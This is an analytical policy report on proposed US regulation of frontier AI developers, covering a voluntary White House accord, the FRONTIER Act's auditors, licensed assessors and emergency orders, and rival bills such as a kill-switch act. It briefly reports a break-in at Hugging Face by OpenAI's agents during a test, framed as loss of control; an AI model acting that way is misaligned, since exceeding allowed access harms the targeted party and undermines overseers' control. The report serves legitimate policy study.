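For the third, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess the same question as the internal team. Amodei has described the accord as support for evaluators embedded in the companies, but its text does not specify where the auditors will work, what they may see or whether anyone will publish their findings. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the text also does not specify who picks the auditors or which standards they apply.

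The fourth commitment is to have an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find. None of the three state laws requires such a committee.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They stated that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them. A legislator could fairly quote that passage to any of the six companies that later opposed a bill containing the same four steps.

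The White House deserves credit for setting tight December deadlines. Companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, while Illinois will not require one before 2028. However, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. Those are "minimum internal standards", so each company may end up writing its own. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table by the end of January without a completed audit.

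Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, nor did the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, who also attended, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft trains its own large models, and a statute could cover it without its signature.

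### What the accord adds to an RSP

The accord has little in common with a responsible scaling policy, judged by METR's five ingredients. It sets no limits, because it names areas of danger without a level at which anything must happen. It has almost nothing on protections beyond the promise about hacking. It requires monitoring but does not specify any evaluation or how often to run it. If problems emerge, the company will remediate "issues", but the accord does not mention pausing or delaying a release.

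Nearly all of the accord is about accountability, and even there it omits publication, the main thing the state laws secure. It would therefore work best as an addition to a good RSP. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic or OpenAI had followed its own policy would do something useful that no law yet requires. At a company with a vague policy, the same auditor could confirm only that the controls met whatever standard the company had set for itself.

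Breaking the accord is not illegal, so it matches none of the four designs for a binding rule. If Congress copied the text into a statute, the result would be closest to publish-and-follow, without the publishing requirement but with an auditor and a board committee. It would fall short of a minimum-content law because no regulator would write the list of tests and safeguards, and of outside review because the accord's auditors have no say over releases. It would also include no stop power.

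Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer whose bioweapons safeguards are three months late, had signed the accord. Its monitoring found the dangerous ability in March, so the internal team and the auditor could both truthfully report that its controls worked as intended. The board committee would learn that the classifiers and the security upgrade were not ready. The accord would help here by making someone outside management look at the problem, and the independent directors might well insist on waiting until June. But they could also decide that the rival's release justified going ahead and treat a plan to finish the safeguards by June as remediation, and people outside the company might not hear about it.

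State law gives the accord a little more force, because California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could apply to a large developer that wrongly claimed to have the accord's controls in place.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced on 4 October that a new Super Intelligence Force would coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary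 Scott Bessent are members. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The White House has released few details, so most public information comes from press accounts of the Force's charter. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk and recommend improvements that the government can make under its existing authority. The Force's work can continue beyond 120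 days or move to an agency.

The most promising item in the reported charter is the question of whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement could cover much more than the state laws do, because those mostly apply only after someone has been hurt. The Force can only recommend it. To impose it, the administration would need a new statute or a broad reading of an existing one, like the reading Biden needed for his reporting requirement.

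Clayton expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", and has cited the risk-management models that the SEC and the Federal Reserve use. Banks talk constantly with the Federal Reserve about their risks, but its examiners can demand their records and it can penalize them, so the comparison is awkward for a voluntary system. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Trump created the Force, and a later president could dissolve it just as easily.

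### The argument over self-policing

NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters after the September meeting, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." He called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His main argument was about China. He said the race had no second place and the United States was well ahead, and he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

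The stronger case for the accord is that it covers the main American developers at once, so none of them has to adopt the controls alone. They could start immediately and can revise the details as they learn. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in what each laboratory builds.

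Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks of AI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the danger, because developers make the unsafe decisions while the public suffers the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, expected the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improved.

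The critics have the stronger argument on whether the accord can last. Its supporters' best point, that the companies all move together, holds only if they all stay in the accord. If one company falls behind and drops a burdensome control, the others can only complain or do the same. NEPM noted that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, so early compliance will not reveal much about how they behave when a commitment is a real burden.

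*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes an apparent White House shift between June and September from government scrutiny of new models to corporate self-policing. Both arrangements are voluntary, so the change is smaller than it sounds, but it did affect who gets the information. In the June process a company gives its model to government testers, while under the accord auditors report to the company's own board.

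### What CAISI can and cannot compel

CAISI, the government's specialist office for testing frontier models, can test models that companies agree to share before release and help develop measurements and voluntary standards. It has no power to compel developers, so it cannot demand a model or a company's own test results, fine anyone or delay a release.

The June order did little to change this. It does not name CAISI. The NSA decides on each model, and the Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the new assessments may build on the evaluations CAISI already performs. The accord does not give CAISI a role either.

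Cooperation has some advantages for a small office like CAISI. Companies may share more with testers who cannot punish them, and CAISI needs their help because the government lacks much of the access, methods and talent that frontier testing requires. But a developer can turn CAISI away when its findings would be most valuable, for instance when a model has done badly and a competitor is about to release a better one.

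Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed in June that Congress pass a law requiring testing. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate every covered model before release but could not block it, and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that such a requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

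## How the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act would require large AI developers nationwide to publish and follow a safety framework, as three states already do or soon will. It would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, and let the Secretary of Commerce halt a dangerous model in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and two more members of each party joined them as sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

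The bill uses parts of all four designs: publish-and-follow, minimum content, outside review and stop power. Its main weakness is that if an outside assessor finds a model's safeguards inadequate, the developer can usually still release the model legally unless the Secretary steps in.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing, revenue and spending. Companies in higher tiers also have all the duties of lower tiers.

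| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys it; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year; register; send the government summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
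| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether their safeguards are adequate |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. It also praises the bill for closing a loophole in an earlier draft, which would have let a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue train frontier models without any obligations under the bill. But the loophole is only partly closed. Such a laboratory would have to report incidents, but it would not need a framework until it had earned $50 million, and it would have to publish a report on a model only if it deployed that model. A company could spend $20 billion on a system for its own researchers, sell nothing, and stay in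 the lowest tier.

The bill partly adopts Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by what they spend. A developer's tier depends on its spending, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has crossed the 10^26 compute threshold, and its framework has to cover only models above that threshold. As under the state laws, this could leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

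A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs this official to consider advances in algorithms. Such advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let a company build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, but only Congress could lower it.

The bill clearly handles incidents better than the state laws do. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody had been hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably count as loss of control, although the bill does not define the phrase. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers help with a "cyber weapon", so it should include attacks that human hackers direct closely.

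### The framework and its minimum contents

Section 4 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that covers much the same topics as those in the state laws. Every year an outside auditor must check whether the developer has followed it, under rules that closely match those in Illinois and have the same limits.

The fines would be higher than in the states because each day of a violation would count as a separate violation. A company that ignored its framework from 1 March to 1 June could owe up to $92 million, at $1 million a day. The US attorney general could sue, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the federal reports. A federal suit would pause a state's suit over the same violations.

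The ban on false statements is weaker than the states' version. It applies only to the report on each new model, and only if the developer knowingly misleads. It would not cover a company's lies about its safeguards in a blog post, or even in the framework, though ordinary consumer law might.

Section 3 could improve the frameworks considerably. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for them, and requires a review of those regulations every year. This minimum-content design is the part of the bill most likely to help with a framework full of vague phrases like "may consider". A rule that every framework must name its thresholds and tests would be easy to defend in court, since the bill requires the regulations to address thresholds. A rule that set the thresholds itself would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. A company's lawyers would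 surely quote the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

The bill fines companies for violating section 4, but section 4 mistakenly omits any requirement to meet the minimums set under section 3. Trahan's summary is written as if frameworks must meet those minimums, and a court might well agree. Adding one sentence to the bill that states the requirement would remove the doubt.

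The bill repeats the states' rule on changes, so a company can rewrite its framework at any time and justify the change up to 30 days later. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the minimum requirements must address how companies update their frameworks. A regulation could, for example, require every framework to include a 90-day delay on changes that loosen a safeguard, though the bill does not require such a delay.

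A lot therefore depends on who the Under Secretary is. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, argues that this person would be among the most important in the world for regulating frontier AI. Yet the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The post attributes this to a quirk of naming. An earlier draft gave most of the job to the director of CAISI, whom the Secretary would also have appointed. The bill does not mention CAISI.

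### Licensed assessors and the benefit-risk test

A very large developer would need both an auditor and an IVO. The auditor would check whether the company kept its promises, and the IVO would assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The IVO's assessment would address the main failing of publish-and-follow.

To get a license, an IVO must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with the tests and methods it will use. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the assessment covers internal use as well as released models. It then works as follows:

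1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the company at the same time, listing any deficiencies and the corrections it recommends.
2. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. The IVO has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government its response with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

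If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the IVO must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

The company still chooses its IVO, so it has some scope to look for a lenient one. To discourage leniency, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had pointed out the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the company failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find. Lawsuits are less of a threat to them, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. It is a separate question whether enough competent assessors would apply for licenses.

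The IVO has to apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and the size of both. One natural way to write this is:

anticipated benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm if it happens

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a pandemic that would do $10 trillion in damage. The model passes if the probability that it causes the pandemic is below 0.5 percent. It would pass at one in 500, where the expected harm is $20 billion, but fail at one in 100, where the expected harm is $100 billion. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to distinguish these two cases, so two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

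The bill supplies no numbers for this test, and it does not specify how to value a life, whether the developer's own profits count as a benefit, or how confident the assessor must be. The test allows more danger from more useful models. If the benefits in the example were $500 billion, a 4 percent chance of the pandemic would pass. The test also covers only one model at a time. If five companies each had a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 5 percent.

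The definition of catastrophic risk also allows a developer to argue that a rival has already released something just as dangerous. It covers help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available". A separate exclusion for public information, like the one in the state laws, does not count a rival's chatbot as a public source. But the two provisions are worded differently, so a developer could reasonably argue that help from any chatbot open to the public is publicly available.

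There are good reasons to use a general standard anyway. A number written into a statute in 2026 could be useless by 2028, and the Under Secretary could make the standard more specific by approving some assessment methods and rejecting others. The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it approves drugs, but it has clinical trial results, while an AI assessor would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A safer version would keep the comparison and add an absolute limit on risk that no benefit could justify exceeding. SaferAI's researchers have long wanted companies to state a limit like that.

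The bigger problem is that nothing happens automatically when a company fails the test. The bill fines a company for not hiring an IVO, refusing it access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts in its response, but not for having inadequate safeguards or ignoring the recommended corrections. A company also does not need a favorable assessment before it releases a model, so it could release one a week after its IVO's visit and wait months for the next regular report. Publication would still put a good deal of pressure on a company, because customers, insurers and legislators would learn that its own assessor thought its safeguards inadequate.

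### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers every frontier developer, including those with no revenue.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. It can ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has the burden of showing that the evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly but must make new findings each time.

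Until a final order follows, a company can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, so the government could keep a product off the market for six weeks before any judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. The federal district court in Washington can then set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order remains in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who do so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

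The Secretary could tailor an order to allow a model only for certain users, or only once certain safeguards are in place. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trains largely on that model's outputs or weights. This matters because a developer can keep working on a model it does not release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But an order can do little about weights that other people have already downloaded, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

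The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which is less demanding than "imminent" sounds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now, even if any attack is years away. A model that could already help a terrorist make a biological weapon might therefore pose an imminent risk on its first day of use. A court might still give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and a cautious Secretary would probably want evidence of a specific threat.

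Section 8 is also the only law that federal officials, including the president, could use to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to this section. A president could not, for instance, use the Defense Production Act to stop a training run for that reason. If an agency tried, its order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

Companies have a fair case for this rule. It gives them a known procedure with deadlines, a hearing and eventually a judge, and it makes it harder for an administration to invent an emergency to punish a developer it dislikes. But the Secretary "may" act and never has to. If the Secretary was slow, or too friendly with the company, the National Security Agency could not step in to restrict the model, even if its own tests had revealed the danger. The president could still pressure the Secretary or appoint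 a new one. The broad definition of "imminent" makes the problem worse, because no one else can act on any risk that the Secretary has power over.

Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer whose bioweapons safeguards will be three months late, is very large. In March it drops its promise to wait and releases the model. This is legal if the Under Secretary has not restricted changes to such promises. Northgate has to publish its test results with the release, so the public would learn about the danger unless it redacted the results on security grounds. Its IVO would probably report within days that the safeguards are inadequate. Northgate could reply that the safeguards will be ready in June, keep selling the model, and pay no fine.

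But if the IVO decides that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model until both safeguards are ready. A provisional order followed by one final order could together last 135 days, more than enough to reach June. The bill can therefore produce the right result only if the IVO calls the risk imminent and the Secretary acts. The Secretary would need a separate order for the rival that released a similar model first.

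### What the bill would stop states from doing

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate how other businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. According to Trahan's office, the section is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315.

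The word "new" makes it less certain that the Act would displace the three existing state laws. It could mean obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, in which case the three laws would survive. The sponsors evidently meant obligations beyond the federal ones, and the ban on states "enforcing" such laws supports that reading. If Congress wants to displace the three laws, it should say so more clearly.

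The ceiling also covers far more developers than the federal duties do. Those duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but section 9 applies to the developer of any AI model. A state could not require a small company with a specialized biology model to disclose its catastrophic risks, even though the bill itself would require nothing of that company. Nor could a state require this disclosure for powerful models that a large developer trains just below that threshold. This is the worst feature of the July version because it would create a gap where no government could require transparency about the most serious risks.

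Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but companies would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. For part of that year, states might be unable to enforce their laws, and the federal replacements would not yet apply.

On the other hand, section 9 does not mention limits on releasing dangerous models. On its face, the bill would still allow a state law like SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed and which would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Such a law is outside the three areas in section 9, which are disclosure, audits and incident reports, though the milder state laws that exist would be displaced. Developers would certainly argue that a law like SB 1047 conflicted with the federal system. State protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, since it is also outside the three areas.

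### From the June draft to the November outline

The bill began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Trahan's office shows how much they changed the part on frontier AI in seven weeks.

| | June draft | July bill |
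| --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who needs an IVO | The same companies | Only very large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors, with double back pay | None |
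| Who runs it | CAISI, with $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | A new Under Secretary, with no equivalent budget |
| State laws displaced | All laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

The preemption clause was the most contentious part of the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported immediate scrutiny from groups including Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO labor federation. The Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group supported the draft. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and his fellow chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

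The July version won over some critics. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge now backed the bill because it displaced state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions but still wanted improvements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

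The July bill's preemption is narrower than the June clause's, but it is permanent. The June clause would have expired after three years, forcing Congress to revisit the subject. Under the July bill, the federal rules could become outdated while the states remained unable to replace them.

The sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower section from the July bill, and it is hard to see why. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the section the best-thought-out part of the draft and notes that the July bill still creates a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them afterwards.

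Pressure for a stronger bill grew after the Hugging Face break-in. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models and have the committee take up the bill in September. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a new version. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the new version turns section 9 into "floor preemption", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text.

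Trahan's version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico for these details and for the news that Obernolte had not signed on and Trahan might go ahead without him.

A floor would solve most of the problems with section 9. If it let states regulate models that the federal law does not cover, it would close the gap below 10^26 operations. States could also respond if the federal rules fell behind. The drafters would still have to say how to compare two laws. California gives companies longer to report incidents than the July bill does, but it bans false statements more broadly and protects some whistleblowers. If a court compared the laws as a whole, California could lose its stronger provisions along with its weaker ones. It would be better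 to compare them provision by provision and let states keep any duty that the federal law lacks.

The duties on AI that builds AI may matter even more, because the state laws do not cover automated research in its own right. Under Trahan's outline, developers would have to disclose more about this research, and auditors could check what they disclosed. As reported, these duties would provide only transparency, and the outline contains nothing like the speed limits that Amodei has proposed. A company could therefore tell the government that AI was taking over its research and continue without slowing down.

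### Rival proposals

On the same day as Trahan, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published their own outline, the SAFE AI Act, which has much in common with hers. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes mandatory frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority over dangerous models, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Unlike Trahan's revision so far, the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor who has publicly accepted a floor.

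Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, focuses on the power to stop AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to remain able to shut their systems down, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured tests. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, although Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that incident. The FRONTIER Act handles such cases much better because it covers internal use.

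The American AI Security Act would do the most to close the gap between assessment and release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each covered model for 30 days before release, and possibly for 30 more. The agency would look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and the company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. The bill would turn Trump's voluntary review into something close to a license, but it would not cover models that a company kept for its own use.

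In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed a stricter testing rule than the one OpenAI suggested in June 2026. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Companies would have to cooperate with the tests but would not have to pass them.

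Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI would not use the benefit-risk test, since no expected benefit would make such a system legal. The ban would need a definition of superintelligence that officials could apply before anyone had built such a system, and the dispute over perplexity suggests that this definition would be hard to write.

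## Finding the votes for a federal law

Congress has not passed any of these bills. In 2025 it fought mainly over whether to stop states from regulating AI, and it never voted on binding federal rules for frontier developers. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 have made a law more likely. From January, Democrats will have 260 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if they stay united they will need only four Republican senators to pass a bill. They will probably also need President Trump to sign it. He wants a law that overrides state AI laws, which many supporters of AI safety rules refuse to accept.

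### How Congress spent 2025

Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026 and focused mostly on supporting innovation rather than on safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Party leaders largely decide which bills get a vote, so a safety bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's had little chance. The leaders twice brought forward preemption instead.

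They first tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in that summer's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but Senate rules limit it to provisions that mainly concern federal money, and a ban on state laws does not obviously qualify. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes how Senator Ted Cruz of Texas kept rewriting the ban to comply. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to federal broadband grants. The bill added $500 million to the grant program, but Alvarez thought the new wording probably put all of the program's $42.5 billion at risk.

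The ban was also very broad. Its definition of an AI system could have covered almost any software. The Senate version had no exception for criminal law, so it might have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version with Cruz and then turned against it. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also written to Congress to oppose the moratorium, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to remove the moratorium. The rest of the bill passed 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking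 the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

The 99 to 1 vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, blames its defeat on the way Cruz had to draft it for a budget bill, and doubts that nearly every senator objected to the idea. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the result would let senators work together on a federal framework. The Senate refused only to take power from the states without putting anything in its place.

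House Republican leaders tried again that November, promoting new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes and presidents rarely veto. Trump backed the idea, but some of his supporters did not. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quoted a conservative family-policy researcher who blamed Trump's unpopular AI policy on his adviser David Sacks, whom the researcher called a representative of Big Tech. The defense bill passed without preemption, the second failure in six months (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). Trump signed his order against state AI laws the same month.

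### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework would override state laws on developers' liability, shield developers from lawsuits and create no new federal agency to write rules. The technology industry praised it. The White House also asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI.

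None of those requests would impose a safety duty on frontier developers, so the framework offered supporters of binding RSPs very little in exchange for giving up the state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

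Senators had two different ideas for reaching a single standard. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, explains that Blackburn's draft would explicitly override any state law that conflicted with it. Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would instead write CAISI, the government's AI testing office, into law and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, thinks their approach could displace state law even without a clause saying so.

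Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was a more serious offer to the safety side because it paired its three-year freeze on state laws with binding federal duties.

### Why preemption is the price

Companies would rather follow one rule than fifty. States considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued for a single rule in Washington on 1 December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his example of online safety rules that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. He thought differing state laws would hurt small businesses most, and that some services might leave states with difficult rules.

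CCIA's economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of what state laws cost.

The argument that state laws conflict is also much weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. The three state laws are so similar that a developer meeting the strictest version of each duty should have little trouble complying with any of them. For a frontier developer, the main benefit of preemption is protection from the next state law, which might set capability thresholds or let officials judge its safeguards. Preemption is also the most valuable thing Congress can offer. A company has little reason to support new audits, fines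 and emergency orders unless the same bill removes something it likes even less.

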